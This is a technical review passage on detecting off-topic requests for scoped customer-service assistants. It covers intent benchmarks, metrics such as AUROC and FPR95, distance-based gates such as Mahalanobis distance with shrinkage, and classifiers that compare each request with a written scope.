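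Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, compared near and far requests more directly. They split the 15 intents in each of CLINC150's banking and credit-card domains into ten permitted intents and five similar ones that they held out. For instance, asking for a bill's balance was permitted, but asking for its due date was off-topic. In BANKING77 they held out 27 intents at random. They used CLINC150's own off-topic set for the far requests. When they checked 100 of those, only four were related to banking and none to credit cards.

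The detectors, including one based on RoBERTa, learned from five examples of each permitted intent and refused a request when the classifier's highest probability fell below a threshold.

| Permitted requests | Far requests caught | Near requests caught | Permitted requests sorted correctly, far test | Permitted requests sorted correctly, near test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 banking | 97.0% | 78.4% | 83.8% | 83.8% |
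| CLINC150 credit cards | 96.7% | 86.8% | 81.2% | 64.5% |
| BANKING77 | 93.9% | 83.1% | 62.1% | 43.0% |

The first two rows are the cleaner comparison because all their requests come from CLINC150. BANKING77's questions keep their capitals and question marks, which may have helped RoBERTa recognise the borrowed requests in the last row.

The drop varies by model. On CLINC150 banking, another model, ELECTRA, caught slightly more near requests (89.4%) than far ones (87.3%). But Zhang and colleagues tuned the threshold separately for each test, and ELECTRA's better result on near requests meant sorting fewer permitted requests correctly (64.8%, down from 75.5% on the far test).

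Shared vocabulary explains only part of the confusion. The researchers blanked out the five words that confusable intents most often shared, and RoBERTa still mixed up most of the pairs. One question about a due date was reduced to little more than "what day" and "my water", and the model still classified it as a question about bill balances with 84% confidence.

A common test procedure hides this difference by pooling both kinds of request. *DROID* (Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues, 2025) follows earlier work in keeping 25, 50 or 75% of a dataset's intents as permitted. It treats the rest as off-topic and adds all 1,200 of CLINC150's off-topic requests to every test, even when the permitted requests come from another dataset. BANKING77 has 3,080 test questions, so holding out a quarter of them gives about 770 near requests, and about 60% of the off-topic requests then come from CLINC150. A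 gate that caught all the CLINC150 requests but missed half the near ones would still catch about 80% of the off-topic requests.

*OpenAutoNLU* (Arshinov, Boriskin and colleagues, 2026) sorts off-topic test items into four groups by their distance from the permitted intents. The closest items come from the same subject area as a permitted intent, the next closest from other areas of the same dataset, and the third group from another dataset. The fourth group is random letters, which few customers would send. Testers could report results for near and far items separately, but the paper's main results combine them.

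The best off-topic F1 in those results was 0.43 on BANKING77 and 0.78 on SNIPS. F1 combines the share of off-topic requests caught with the share of refusals that were correct. The BANKING77 test includes only about as many off-topic requests as one large intent has, so F1 can be low even if the gate catches most of them. For example, with 40 off-topic requests and 3,000 permitted ones, a gate that caught all 40 and wrongly refused 3% of the permitted ones would have an F1 of 0.47.

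### How a high AUROC can hide a poor FPR95

Mixing far and near requests also makes AUROC misleading. Suppose a test contains 100 permitted requests and 100 off-topic ones, of which 90 are far and ten are near. Every far request gets a higher off-topic score than every permitted one. The near requests land in the middle of the permitted ones, above 50 of them and below the other 50. The AUROC is therefore

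(90 × 100 + 10 × 50) / (100 × 100) = 0.95.

To catch 95% of the off-topic requests, the gate has to catch five of the near requests. The threshold must then drop to the middle of the permitted scores, where the gate refuses 50 of the 100 permitted requests. The FPR95 is therefore 50%, even though the AUROC looks excellent. On the near requests alone, the AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

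The same gate scores much better under the other definition of FPR95. If the threshold accepts 95% of permitted requests, the gate lets in all ten near requests and none of the far ones, for an FPR95 of 10%. This version gives a poor score in the opposite case, when a few permitted requests have unusually high off-topic scores. One previously published method that Uppaal and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.935 on a borrowed dataset but still accepted 71% of the off-topic texts.

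Gangal and colleagues' results on ROSTD show that detectors with similar AUROCs can refuse very different shares of permitted requests. One detector was a density model trained on permitted requests. Another compared that model's probability for each sentence with the probability from a model trained on copies of those requests with random words swapped in. Their AUROCs were 0.954 and 0.947, but when set to catch 95% of off-topic sentences, the first detector refused 19% of permitted requests and the second refused 37%.

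### Wrong labels and overlapping intents

According to Podolskiy and colleagues, mislabelled items caused the top errors on CLINC150. For example, a request for the day's weather forecast is labelled off-topic although weather is a permitted intent. Because scores on CLINC150 are already close to perfect, small improvements may be weak evidence that a detector is better.

The labels in BANKING77 look worse. Ying and Thomas (2022), in *Label Errors in BANKING77*, used two automatic methods to flag more than 1,400 of its 10,003 training questions, or 14%, as possible errors. For example, "Can you tell me the status of my new card?" has the label for lost or stolen cards. Removing the flagged questions raised a classifier's accuracy from 88% to 92%. This is limited evidence of wrong labels, because the methods flag questions that are hard to classify, and removing those would raise accuracy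 even if every label were right. The two methods agreed on only 127 questions, and nobody had yet checked the full list by hand.

Overlapping intents are a bigger problem for topic gates than individual labeling mistakes. Ying and Thomas found two customers asking much the same question, how long a card would take to arrive, with one labeled "card arrival" and the other "card delivery estimate". Zhang and colleagues' random split of BANKING77 makes the first intent permitted and the second off-topic. A gate that treats the two questions alike will be marked wrong on one of them, though no bank would want to answer only one. Some of the low scores on near requests therefore reflect boundaries that no deployer would draw. The drop on CLINC150's banking domain is better evidence, since the researchers chose those intents deliberately.

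CLINC150's off-topic requests also include topics that a general assistant could reasonably cover. *Agentic Clustering*, a method from 2026, uses language models to sort texts into topics without a list of labels. In one run on CLINC150, it produced groups for trivia and household advice and placed 711 of the 1,000 off-topic test requests in topic groups. In another run, it placed 109 there. A trivia question is off-topic only because the list of intents leaves trivia out, so a gate can't identify such requests unless it is given the scope.

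SNIPS has become too easy in a different way. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested how well 41 models chose the right intent. On SNIPS, 32 of them exceeded 80% accuracy, including some that did very badly on other test sets, while none exceeded 80% on BANKING77. The study didn't test whether models could reject off-topic requests, but a set with only seven easily separated intents is unlikely to be a demanding test of that either.

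### What assistant traffic adds

Requests in these sets are short, averaging about seven words in SNIPS and ROSTD, eight in CLINC150 and twelve in BANKING77. A customer who pastes a debt collector's letter into the chat may send several hundred words, with the question in the last line. A high score on CLINC150 is weak evidence that a gate will find the question in such a long message.

Most of the sets also give each message exactly one intent. But customers often combine requests, so an assistant might need to explain a bill and decline to write a Python script in reply to the same message. *NLU++* (2022) allows several labels per message and criticises earlier sets that join single-intent sentences together, because real combined requests are more complex. *Known Intents, New Combinations* (2026) still uses synthetic messages built from templates for its main test of combined requests.

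Some messages, such as "The savings one" and "Make it higher" in *NLU++*, depend on what came before them for their meaning, so a gate can't judge them in isolation. In the banking dialogues from *Multi-View Zero-Shot Open Intent Induction from Dialogues* (2023), 2,325 utterances, or 63% of the total, matched none of the listed intents, mostly because they were everyday conversation. A gate that refused all of them would turn away customers who were only being polite. By contrast, off-topic requests make up 18% of CLINC150's test data, and every permitted intent is equally common.

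The people who wrote the requests in these test sets had no reason to try to get past a topic filter. CLINC150's crowd workers were completing writing tasks, and ROSTD's annotators were asked to write off-topic sentences. Neither group saw a refusal and tried again with different wording, as someone who wants free code from a support bot would.

Finally, none of the main test sets includes a written rule defining its scope. They provide intent names and examples, which are enough for a gate that measures similarity but not for testing whether a gate can follow a rule such as "answer billing questions, but not legal ones". Testers can write a rule from the intent names, but it will contain only the distinctions those names make.

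Newer work fills some of these gaps. In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) tested their detector on real off-topic messages from a deployed system that handles tens of thousands of interactions a day. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) tests AI agents mid-task with questions that are related to the task but unanswerable. OffTopicEval, a benchmark for assistants, comes closer to testing against a written scope.

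Recent papers still use the old test sets. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026) tests on CLINC150 and excludes multi-turn conversations and messages with more than one intent. *The Hidden States Cookbook* (2026) adds artificial noise to CLINC150 and BANKING77 to imitate real messages. The paper's industry partner, the procurement company Axya, could not share customer conversations for privacy, legal and contractual reasons.

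## Measuring distance from permitted examples

Many of the gates researchers have run on these test sets learn only from permitted examples. They measure how far a request is from those examples and refuse it when the distance exceeds a threshold.

To build such a gate, the telephone company might take 2,000 billing questions from its logs and run each through an encoder, a model that turns a text x into an embedding φ(x). It then divides every embedding by its own length,

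z = φ(x) / ‖φ(x)‖,

and stores the results, which all have length 1 and differ only in direction. The gate computes z for each new request in the same way and scores the request by its position relative to the stored vectors.

The cheapest score uses only the centroid μ, which is the average of the stored vectors:

s(x) = 1 − (z · μ) / ‖μ‖

The fraction is the cosine similarity between the request and the centroid. It is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so a less similar request gets a higher score.

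A nearest-neighbour gate keeps all 2,000 vectors. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022), which tested the idea on photographs, sorts the stored vectors by their distance from the new input and uses the distance to the k-th one, z₍ₖ₎:

s(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

A larger k makes the gate less sensitive to mistakes in the 2,000 examples. With k = 1, one pasta recipe included by mistake would let other pasta recipes through, whereas with k = 5 it would take five. But a larger k also makes the gate more likely to refuse rare legitimate requests. If only three of the examples mention a death, the fifth-nearest neighbour of the woman's question about her father's account is a message about something else.

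*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes a way to set the threshold without any off-topic requests. The company measures the distance from each of its 2,000 stored examples to that example's k-th nearest neighbour and sorts the distances from smallest to largest. If it will tolerate wrongly refusing 5% of billing requests, it uses the 1,900th distance as the threshold. About 5% of future billing requests should then be refused, provided they resemble the stored ones. The procedure does not estimate how many off-topic requests the assistant will accept.

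### A distance that allows for spread

Both of these scores treat every direction in the embedding space alike, although permitted requests may vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. Mahalanobis distance takes this into account:

d(x) = √[ (φ(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ) ]

Here μ is the mean of the permitted embeddings, which are usually not scaled to length 1. Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each dimension varies and how each pair of dimensions varies together. Multiplying by its inverse, Σ⁻¹, gives less weight to directions in which permitted requests vary more. If the scope has several intents, the gate computes a mean for each, uses one Σ for all of them, and takes the smallest distance. Some papers leave out the square root, but this doesn't change the ranking.

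Suppose embeddings had only two dimensions, and the permitted ones had mean (0, 0), a horizontal variance of 4, a vertical variance of 0.25, and no correlation between the dimensions. The standard deviations are then 2 and 0.5.

| Request | Euclidean distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| A, at (3, 0) | √(3² + 0²) = 3 | √(3²/4 + 0²/0.25) = 1.5 |
| B, at (0, 1.5) | √(0² + 1.5²) = 1.5 | √(0²/4 + 1.5²/0.25) = 3 |

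Mahalanobis distance reverses the ranking, so with a threshold of 2, a gate using Euclidean distance refuses A and accepts B, while a gate using Mahalanobis distance accepts A and refuses B. If the permitted requests follow a bell curve in each direction, about 13% of them lie at least as far out horizontally as A, but fewer than 0.3% lie as far out vertically as B. The Euclidean gate would therefore refuse a fairly ordinary request and accept one unlike almost anything customers send.

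Whether Mahalanobis distance helps a topic gate depends on what the high-variance and low-variance directions represent. If customers write about one subject in many styles, style varies more than subject, so the distance gives more weight to differences in subject, as the deployer wants. If the examples all came from one web form and cover many subjects, the distance could give more weight to style, and the gate would refuse customers because their writing style is unusual.

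### The result that established the method

Xu, He and colleagues had already applied Euclidean and Mahalanobis distance to off-topic intents in *A Deep Generative Distance-Based Classifier for Out-of-Domain Detection with Mahalanobis Space*. But a 2021 comparison by Podolskiy and colleagues made Mahalanobis distance the method later work tried to improve on. They trained several encoders to classify the permitted intents of CLINC150, ROSTD and SNIPS, then compared distance-based scores with the classifier's confidence. The CLINC150 results, averaged over ten runs, were as follows.

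| Encoder | Score | AUROC | Permitted requests refused when catching 95% of off-topic ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | Confidence | 0.915 | 31.7% |
| Small convolutional network | Mahalanobis | 0.952 | 16.4% |
| RoBERTa | Confidence | 0.971 | 11.6% |
| RoBERTa | Mahalanobis | 0.984 | 6.8% |

Replacing the small network with RoBERTa cut wrongful refusals by more than half when both used Mahalanobis distance. Replacing RoBERTa's confidence score with Mahalanobis distance cut them by two fifths. On SNIPS, the same change of score reduced wrongful refusals from 25.5% to 12.3%, but the results varied by ten percentage points or more depending on which intents were held out.

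The researchers also examined why the method worked. After training, the centroids of CLINC150's 150 intents were almost at right angles to one another and nearly the same distance from the origin, and the average cosine similarity between a permitted request and its centroid was 0.96. Permitted requests therefore varied mainly in about 150 directions, far fewer than the embedding has. Off-topic requests also varied in the remaining directions, where permitted requests barely varied. Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance in each direction, so a small departure in one of those directions produces a large distance, as with request B. RoBERTa showed no such pattern before this training, and Euclidean distance, which ignores variance, did far worse than Mahalanobis distance.

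The method made mistakes on tasks related to the permitted ones. CLINC150 has an intent for sending text messages, and the gate wrongly accepted "read my friend's text message". Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) later tested closely related tasks in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* They permitted half the intents in CLINC150's banking domain and treated the other half as off-topic. A trained RoBERTa with Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 0.821.

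### Why five examples per intent are too few

Podolskiy and colleagues had 15,000 training requests for CLINC150, but a company launching an assistant may have only five per intent. Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) showed in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* that Mahalanobis distance fails when there are so few examples, and they attributed the failure to the covariance matrix.

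The version of RoBERTa they used has 768-dimensional embeddings. ROSTD has 12 intents, so five examples of each make 60 points, which can vary in at most 59 independent directions. The estimated variance in the other 709 is zero, so Σ has no inverse. A common workaround, the pseudoinverse, gives those directions no weight. In the two-dimensional example, if the available examples all happened to lie on the horizontal axis, request B would get a distance of 0 and the gate would wrongly accept it. The pseudoinverse may also discard many of the directions in which Podolskiy and colleagues found that off-topic requests stand out.

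To check this explanation, Talur and colleagues trained RoBERTa on five examples per intent and varied only the number of requests used to estimate Σ. The AUROC rose from 0.850 with 60 requests to 0.989 with about 30,000, so the embeddings were good enough. Most of the improvement came from the first 400 requests. A company with very few labelled examples but several hundred unlabelled billing messages could therefore improve detection a lot by using those messages only to estimate Σ.

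For companies without such messages, the paper recommends shrinkage, which replaces Σ with

(1 − α) Σ + α (tr(Σ) / d) I

Here tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances, d is the number of dimensions, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The formula reduces every variance slightly and then adds the same small amount to each, so none stays at zero. With the paper's setting of α = 0.1, variances of 4 and 0 become 3.8 and 0.2. Request B's distance rises from 0 to about 3.4, and request A's stays near 1.5.

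The table gives AUROCs with five examples per intent, averaged over 20 random draws. The last column shows the confidence of the same trained classifier.

| Permitted requests | Examples in total | Mahalanobis | With shrinkage | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, merged into 3 broad intents | 15 | 0.714 | 0.949 | 0.930 |
| SNIPS, 5 intents | 25 | 0.766 | 0.902 | 0.893 |
| ROSTD, 12 intents | 60 | 0.851 | 0.944 | 0.921 |
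| CLINC150, 150 intents | 750 | 0.943 | 0.948 | 0.941 |

The loss in performance depends closely on the number of examples, and shrinkage recovers most of it. Shrinkage's advantage over plain confidence is much smaller, about two points or less. On CLINC150, another score computed from the classifier's logits did as well as shrinkage. With ten examples per intent, shrinkage made no difference on CLINC150 but still raised the AUROC on the 12-intent version of ROSTD from 0.944 to 0.974. A simpler correction, which keeps only the variance of each dimension and ignores correlations, was nearly as good throughout.

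With five training examples per ROSTD intent, shrinkage reduced the share of permitted requests that the gate refused from 36% to 19% when it caught 95% of off-topic ones, but few companies would accept refusing even 19%.

### When plain cosine is enough

With some encoders, a deployer can skip the covariance matrix and use cosine similarity instead. Liu and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between pairs of CLINC150 requests. It was 0.999 in RoBERTa, so high that the measure could barely distinguish one request from another, but 0.47 in LLaMA-7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023.

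The researchers then trained LLaMA-7B on the permitted half of CLINC150's banking intents and compared the two distances. The table's last two columns give the share of off-topic requests that each gate let in when it accepted 95% of permitted ones.

| Examples per intent | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, cosine | Let in, Mahalanobis | Let in, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.905 | 100% | 51% |
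| 5 | 0.863 | 0.962 | 61% | 26% |
| 10 | 0.937 | 0.968 | 42% | 16% |
| All | 0.958 | 0.964 | 23% | 15% |

With one example per intent, each example is its own intent's mean, so there is no spread to measure and Mahalanobis distance is no better than guessing. The comparison did not include shrinkage, which might remove part of cosine's lead at five and ten examples. With all the examples, the two performed similarly, and Mahalanobis distance did slightly better in the travel domain.

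Larger models also needed less training. Without training, cosine on LLaMA-7B let in 59% of the off-topic banking requests, compared with 20% on LLaMA-65B. But the larger model ran on four data-centre processors, and a gate that needs that much hardware would lose much of the benefit of stopping requests before they reach the assistant. Compressing the 7B model's numbers to eight bits, a common way to save memory, lowered its AUROC on an easier test from 0.990 to 0.960.

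### Several clusters for one intent

Using a single mean per intent assumes that all requests with that intent lie around one point. But customers disputing a charge might write "I was billed twice" or "please refund the 14th", and these could form two separate groups. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method* (Xu, Kang and Lü, July 2026) proposes a gate that allows for such groups. It uses a small encoder of 22 million parameters without further training and divides each intent's examples into two clusters using the standard k-means algorithm.

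Every cluster has a centroid c and a radius

r = m + λσ,

where m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances from the cluster's examples to c, and λ sets how generous the boundary is. The distance is a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations. Ignoring them is sensible in high dimensions. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, tried estimating a full covariance around each individual point, and detection fell to nearly chance.

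The gate divides the request's distance to each centroid by that cluster's radius and keeps the smallest result:

s(x) = min d(x, c) / r

It accepts the request if s(x) is at most 1, which means the request falls inside at least one cluster. Clusters whose examples are more spread out have wider boundaries.

Xu, Kang and Lü tested the gate on CLINC150, BANKING77 and StackOverflow (20,000 short technical questions in 20 classes), permitting 25, 50 or 75% of the intents. They report that it had the highest off-topic F1 of the methods they compared in every setting. Their comparison omits DROID, a system by Rashwan and colleagues, who had already reported higher scores on the same three datasets in October 2025.

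DROID uses a classifier instead of measuring distance. It passes each request through two frozen encoders, one of them adapted beforehand to unlabelled customer-service text, and feeds the combined embeddings to a small trained classifier. The classifier has an extra class for "anything else", trained on general-knowledge questions and artificial points. Each artificial point is a weighted average, θh₁ + (1 − θ)h₂, of embeddings h₁ and h₂ from two different permitted intents, with θ drawn at random between 0 and 1. DROID refuses a request if the classifier assigns it to the extra class or if the highest class probability is below a threshold, which was 0.7 in the experiments.

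The table compares F1 scores when 75% of the intents are permitted. "Best older method" is the highest score that Xu, Kang and Lü list for any earlier method.

| Dataset | Off-topic: best older method | Off-topic: clusters | Off-topic: DROID | Permitted: best older method | Permitted: clusters | Permitted: DROID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 92.5 | 89.0 | 66.3 | 93.2 |
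| BANKING77 | 69.4 | 86.5 | 91.2 | 86.4 | 70.3 | 89.1 |
| StackOverflow | 74.6 | 75.6 | 90.1 | 87.7 | 80.2 | 87.8 |

The cluster method's gain on BANKING77 is large, but it scores poorly on permitted intents. Xu, Kang and Lü blame the separate models that sort requests after the gate has accepted them, and suggest replacing them. Those models may explain most of the problem, but the gate probably contributes. On CLINC150 they set λ to 0.5. If distances follow a bell curve, about 31% of a cluster's own examples then lie outside its radius, although a neighbouring cluster may still accept some of them. They also used some off-topic examples to choose λ, so the method needs those as well as permitted requests.

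DROID's lead is also hard to interpret, because every test has CLINC150 requests mixed in. With a quarter of BANKING77's intents permitted, the test has 3,520 off-topic requests and 760 permitted ones. A gate that refused every request would get an off-topic F1 of 90, so DROID's 96.6 is less impressive than it looks. Rashwan and colleagues also say they set the threshold using only permitted requests, but the validation set they describe includes 221 general questions from outside the scope.

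Neither paper's comparison with older methods is fully reliable. Both report the same scores, to two decimal places, for one older method, ADB, on all three datasets. Because the papers divide the data differently, at least one paper's ADB scores must come from elsewhere. In DROID's results, the StackOverflow row for classifier confidence is identical to the CLINC150 row, presumably because of a copying error.

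The most useful finding for a deployer may be how much the encoder matters. With a quarter of BANKING77's intents permitted, DROID's F1 on permitted requests was 91 with an encoder adapted to text from CLINC150, but 66 with a generic version of that encoder.

### What each variant costs

| Gate | What it stores | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine to a centroid | One vector | A few permitted examples, without intent labels |
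| k-th nearest neighbour | Every example | At least k examples of each kind of permitted request |
| Mahalanobis | A mean per intent and one covariance matrix | Several hundred examples, or fewer with shrinkage |
| Several clusters per intent | Two centroids per intent, with variances and radii | Intent labels and some off-topic examples |
| DROID | Two encoders and 1.56 million trained parameters | Intent labels, unlabelled text for adaptation, and borrowed off-topic questions |

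For 768-dimensional embeddings, the centroid takes 768 numbers, the covariance matrix about 590,000, and 2,000 stored examples about 1.5 million. These are all small, and computing the distance takes little work compared with running the encoder. Most of the deployer's effort therefore goes into the encoder and the labelling. A deployer that trains an encoder on the permitted intents, as Podolskiy and colleagues did, also has to retrain it when adding a topic, whereas a nearest-neighbour gate with a frozen encoder needs only the new examples and a new threshold.

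Ganguly and colleagues report that their gate, which runs three encoders, took 60 to 156 milliseconds per batch of 8 to 64 texts on a data-centre processor. Llama Guard, a language model that classifies harmful content, took 677 milliseconds for a batch of eight.

However, that gate is accurate partly because it compares each text with the other texts under test as well as with the stored examples. In tests on offensive and otherwise harmful text, the full version wrongly flagged roughly 1 to 2% of acceptable texts, while a version that used only the stored examples wrongly flagged 20 to 35%. A billing assistant that judges each message as it arrives would perform more like the second version, unless it kept a pool of recent traffic for comparison.

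### Where distance fails

Distance works well when permitted and off-topic subjects are plainly different, but for many scopes the difference is less clear. Ganguly and colleagues found that when the scope was mathematics and the off-topic texts were about philosophy, literature or cooking, nearly every method they tried separated the two almost perfectly.

Suppose the telephone company also wants its assistant to help with broken handsets. If billing questions point in the direction (1, 0) and repair questions in the direction (0, 1), the centroid lies on the diagonal between them, and every permitted request has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to it. A question about buying a rival's phone on instalments, which is partly about money and partly about handsets, might point towards (0.8, 0.6). Its similarity to the centroid is 0.99, so any threshold that admits the permitted requests also admits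 this question. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such cases. If documents are mixtures of topics, their embeddings lie between the topics' centroids, and a text half about each of two topics would fall at the average of their centroids.

The weakness is less serious for Mahalanobis distance on a trained encoder. Podolskiy and colleagues tried a version with a single mean for all intents, and it did almost as well as the version with one mean per intent and held up better with less data. This is probably because off-topic requests still differ from permitted ones in the directions where no permitted intent varies. A nearest-neighbour gate avoids the problem because it never averages the examples. DROID has a related weakness, since its artificial off-topic points lie between permitted intents, and a message that combines two permitted requests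 may also fall there.

Averaging also happens within a message. Imagine a customer who writes nine sentences about a disputed charge and one asking for a Python script. If the embedding is a weighted average of the two subjects, and these are at right angles, its cosine similarity to a pure billing message is

0.9 / √(0.9² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.99.

Two ordinary billing questions are likely to differ by more than that. Real encoders do not average sentences exactly, and the position of the off-topic sentence may matter. *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* (2024) describes how to check this by inserting irrelevant text at different points in a document and measuring how far the embedding moves. A deployer could do the same with a request for code in the middle of a real complaint. Scoring each sentence separately would flag the request, but it would also flag "I hope you had a good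 weekend", which is just as far from billing.

Very short messages that depend on earlier turns probably lie far from stored examples that are complete questions, even when they are on topic. Embedding such a message together with the previous few turns supplies the missing subject, but a short off-topic request can then go undetected in a long conversation about billing.

The most serious weakness is that embeddings tend to capture a text's subject more reliably than what its writer wants done. "Explain the late fee on my bill" and "Write a poem about the late fee on my bill" share a subject and most of their words, but only the first is a task for a billing assistant. LLaMA's remaining errors in the tests by Liu and colleagues were similar. For example, it misclassified "what is the balance on my bills" as a question about a bank balance.

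Research on other kinds of text supports this. *Topic Is Not Agenda* (2026) examined how well embeddings group scientific papers. Of a paper's ten nearest neighbours, 45 to 52% shared its broad sub-field, but only 15 to 21% shared its specific research agenda. Four independently trained models gave similar results. *Text Embeddings Should Capture Implicit Semantics, Not Just Surface Meaning* (2025) attributes part of the problem to training, because most embedding models learn from search results and paraphrases, which reward literal similarity. On tests of implied meaning, the leading models barely beat a method that only compares words.

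An encoder that produces one fixed embedding per text can't fully solve this, because which similarities matter depends on the deployer's question. *Lend Me Your Eyes* (2026) demonstrates this limit with sets of three messages, in which the first shares the writer's intent with the second and the writer's emotion with the third. The encoder should place the first message nearer the second when the question is about intent, and nearer the third when it is about emotion. A fixed embedding gives the same distances for both questions, so it gets only one of them right for each set and scores 100 out of a possible 200. The paper reports gains for a small encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, using a method that lets the question influence the embedding. For the telephone company, a suitable question might be "What does the customer want the assistant to do?"

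## Classifiers that compare a request with a written scope

A deployer can also give the gate a written scope, such as "Answer questions about billing, but not about the law", and the gate compares each request with that text instead of with stored examples. It estimates p(S, U), the probability that a user's request U is off-topic given the scope S, and refuses the request when p reaches a threshold. Because S is an input, one trained gate can serve many deployers. A company can start covering roaming charges by adding a few words to its scope, without retraining.

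### How a gate reads the two texts

A bi-encoder turns the scope into one vector and the request into another, and a small classifier uses both to classify the request as in or out of scope. The deployer can compute the scope's vector once and store it, so a 20-token request requires encoding only 20 tokens, even if the scope runs to 800. But the encoder summarises the scope without using the request, so a brief exclusion in a long scope may have little effect on the scope's vector.

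A cross-encoder joins the request and the scope into one sequence. Every layer can relate any word of the request to any word of the scope, so the model can compare "legal" in "Is this late fee legal?" with "not about the law". But it must process all 820 tokens again for every request.

The remaining option is to prompt a general language model with both texts and ask whether the request is in scope. This method also processes the texts together, and it needs no training. However, the model may be hundreds of times larger than a typical encoder, and its answer is a generated word. To get a score, the deployer has to ask the model for a number or look at the probability it assigned to each possible verdict.

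### Training a gate before there are any users

The most detailed public test of these designs on topic restriction comes from Singapore's Government Technology Agency. In *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024) set out to build a guardrail before an assistant had any user traffic to train on. They defined an off-topic request as one irrelevant to the domain or scope in the system prompt, and listed difficult cases such as very short and multilingual messages. They included the definition and these cases in instructions for GPT-4o, which generated system prompts with permitted and off-topic requests for each. They used random seed words and changed the sampling settings to vary the output. The final dataset had more than two million pairs of system prompts and requests, balanced between on-topic and off-topic.

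The researchers used only a small part of this data. They give a size of roughly 17,000 for both the training and validation subset and the held-out test set, but don't make clear how the two relate. They fine-tuned a RoBERTa-based cross-encoder and a 33-million-parameter bi-encoder on the training pairs. The bi-encoder is something of a hybrid, because it encodes the texts separately but then has extra layers in which the two encodings can influence each other.

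The table gives their results on 17,201 held-out pairs. The last column, which isn't in the paper, follows from precision (the share of refusals that were correct) and recall (the share of off-topic requests caught) if half the pairs are off-topic.

| Gate | AUROC | Precision | Recall | F1 | Permitted requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-encoder, fine-tuned | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1% |
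| Bi-encoder, fine-tuned | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1% |
| GPT-4o mini asked for a verdict | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 5% |
| GPT-4o told to decline, no gate | – | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 6% |
| GPT-4o mini told to decline, no gate | – | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 16% |
| Nearest neighbours, six examples | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 4% |
| Cosine similarity to the system prompt | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 1% |
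| ColBERT, a search model, untrained for this task | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 28% |
| Cross-encoder, not fine-tuned | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 82% |

The cosine gate missed 58% of off-topic requests, but that figure understates how well it works. Its AUROC of 0.89 means that it ranked requests fairly well, and it refused hardly any permitted ones. A lower threshold would have caught more off-topic requests.

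The last row is more surprising. The same cross-encoder went from worst to best with training, so reading the texts jointly isn't enough by itself. Before fine-tuning, it measured whether two sentences mean the same thing. "You are a billing assistant" and "Why did you charge me twice?" have different meanings, even though the assistant is meant to answer that question. The training pairs trained the model to detect whether a request fits an assistant's purpose.

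GPT-4o mini did nearly as well without any training on the task. At the chosen thresholds, it wrongly refused about five times as many permitted requests as the small fine-tuned models, but its AUROC matched theirs to two decimal places, so a different threshold might have closed much of the gap. Speed is a stronger argument for the small models. On an old, inexpensive data-centre processor, the bi-encoder took 0.027 seconds per pair and the cross-encoder took 0.031.

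Chua and colleagues also tested their gates on JailbreakBench, a collection of harmful and harmless requests. They paired the requests with random specialised system prompts, reasoning that a harmful request is off-topic for almost any narrow assistant. The cross-encoder's AUROC fell to 0.80 and its F1 to 0.72. The bi-encoder scored higher, with an AUROC of 0.92 and an F1 of 0.83, although the cross-encoder had done better on the synthetic test.

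The fall is hard to interpret because a harmless question paired at random with, for example, a healthcare-policy assistant would usually be off-topic too. If the test counted such questions as acceptable, it penalised the gates for correctly refusing them. On three collections that consist mostly of harmful prompts, the bi-encoder caught 86 to 99% and the cross-encoder 74 to 83%. Those tests don't measure how many permitted requests the gates would refuse, so a gate that refused everything would score 100%. Still, the cross-encoder does seem to have missed a fair number of requests unrelated to its scope, despite scores of 0.99 on the synthetic test.

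### Synthetic tests and real requests

GPT-4o wrote both the training and the test pairs from the same instructions. A classifier might therefore learn how GPT-4o writes off-topic requests, in addition to what makes a request off-topic. Requests are also labeled off-topic because GPT-4o was asked to write off-topic ones. A model asked for off-topic examples tends to produce obvious ones, such as the paper's "Write me a Python program".

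To check for this, the researchers tested both gates on pairs from other generators. On 326 pairs from Gemini Pro 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, every score was 0.99. On 29,635 pairs from Llama 3.1 405B, the cross-encoder's recall fell from 0.99 to 0.94 and the bi-encoder's from 0.95 to 0.90. The share of off-topic requests the cross-encoder missed therefore rose about sixfold on the Llama pairs, from about 1% to 6%. The paper lists the bi-encoder's F1 on those pairs as 0.99, but its precision and recall give 0.93. GPT-4o mini's F1 is also listed too high in the table, at 0.91 instead of about 0.88.

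This check makes it unlikely that the gates rely mainly on patterns specific to GPT-4o's output. It is much weaker evidence that they would work on real users' queries, because all four models were presumably given similar instructions about what counts as off-topic. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that real usage might differ significantly and recommend retraining on labelled user queries once an assistant is live. Their agency has used the gate internally since September 2024, typically with a threshold between 0.4 and 0.6, but they report no error rates from that use.

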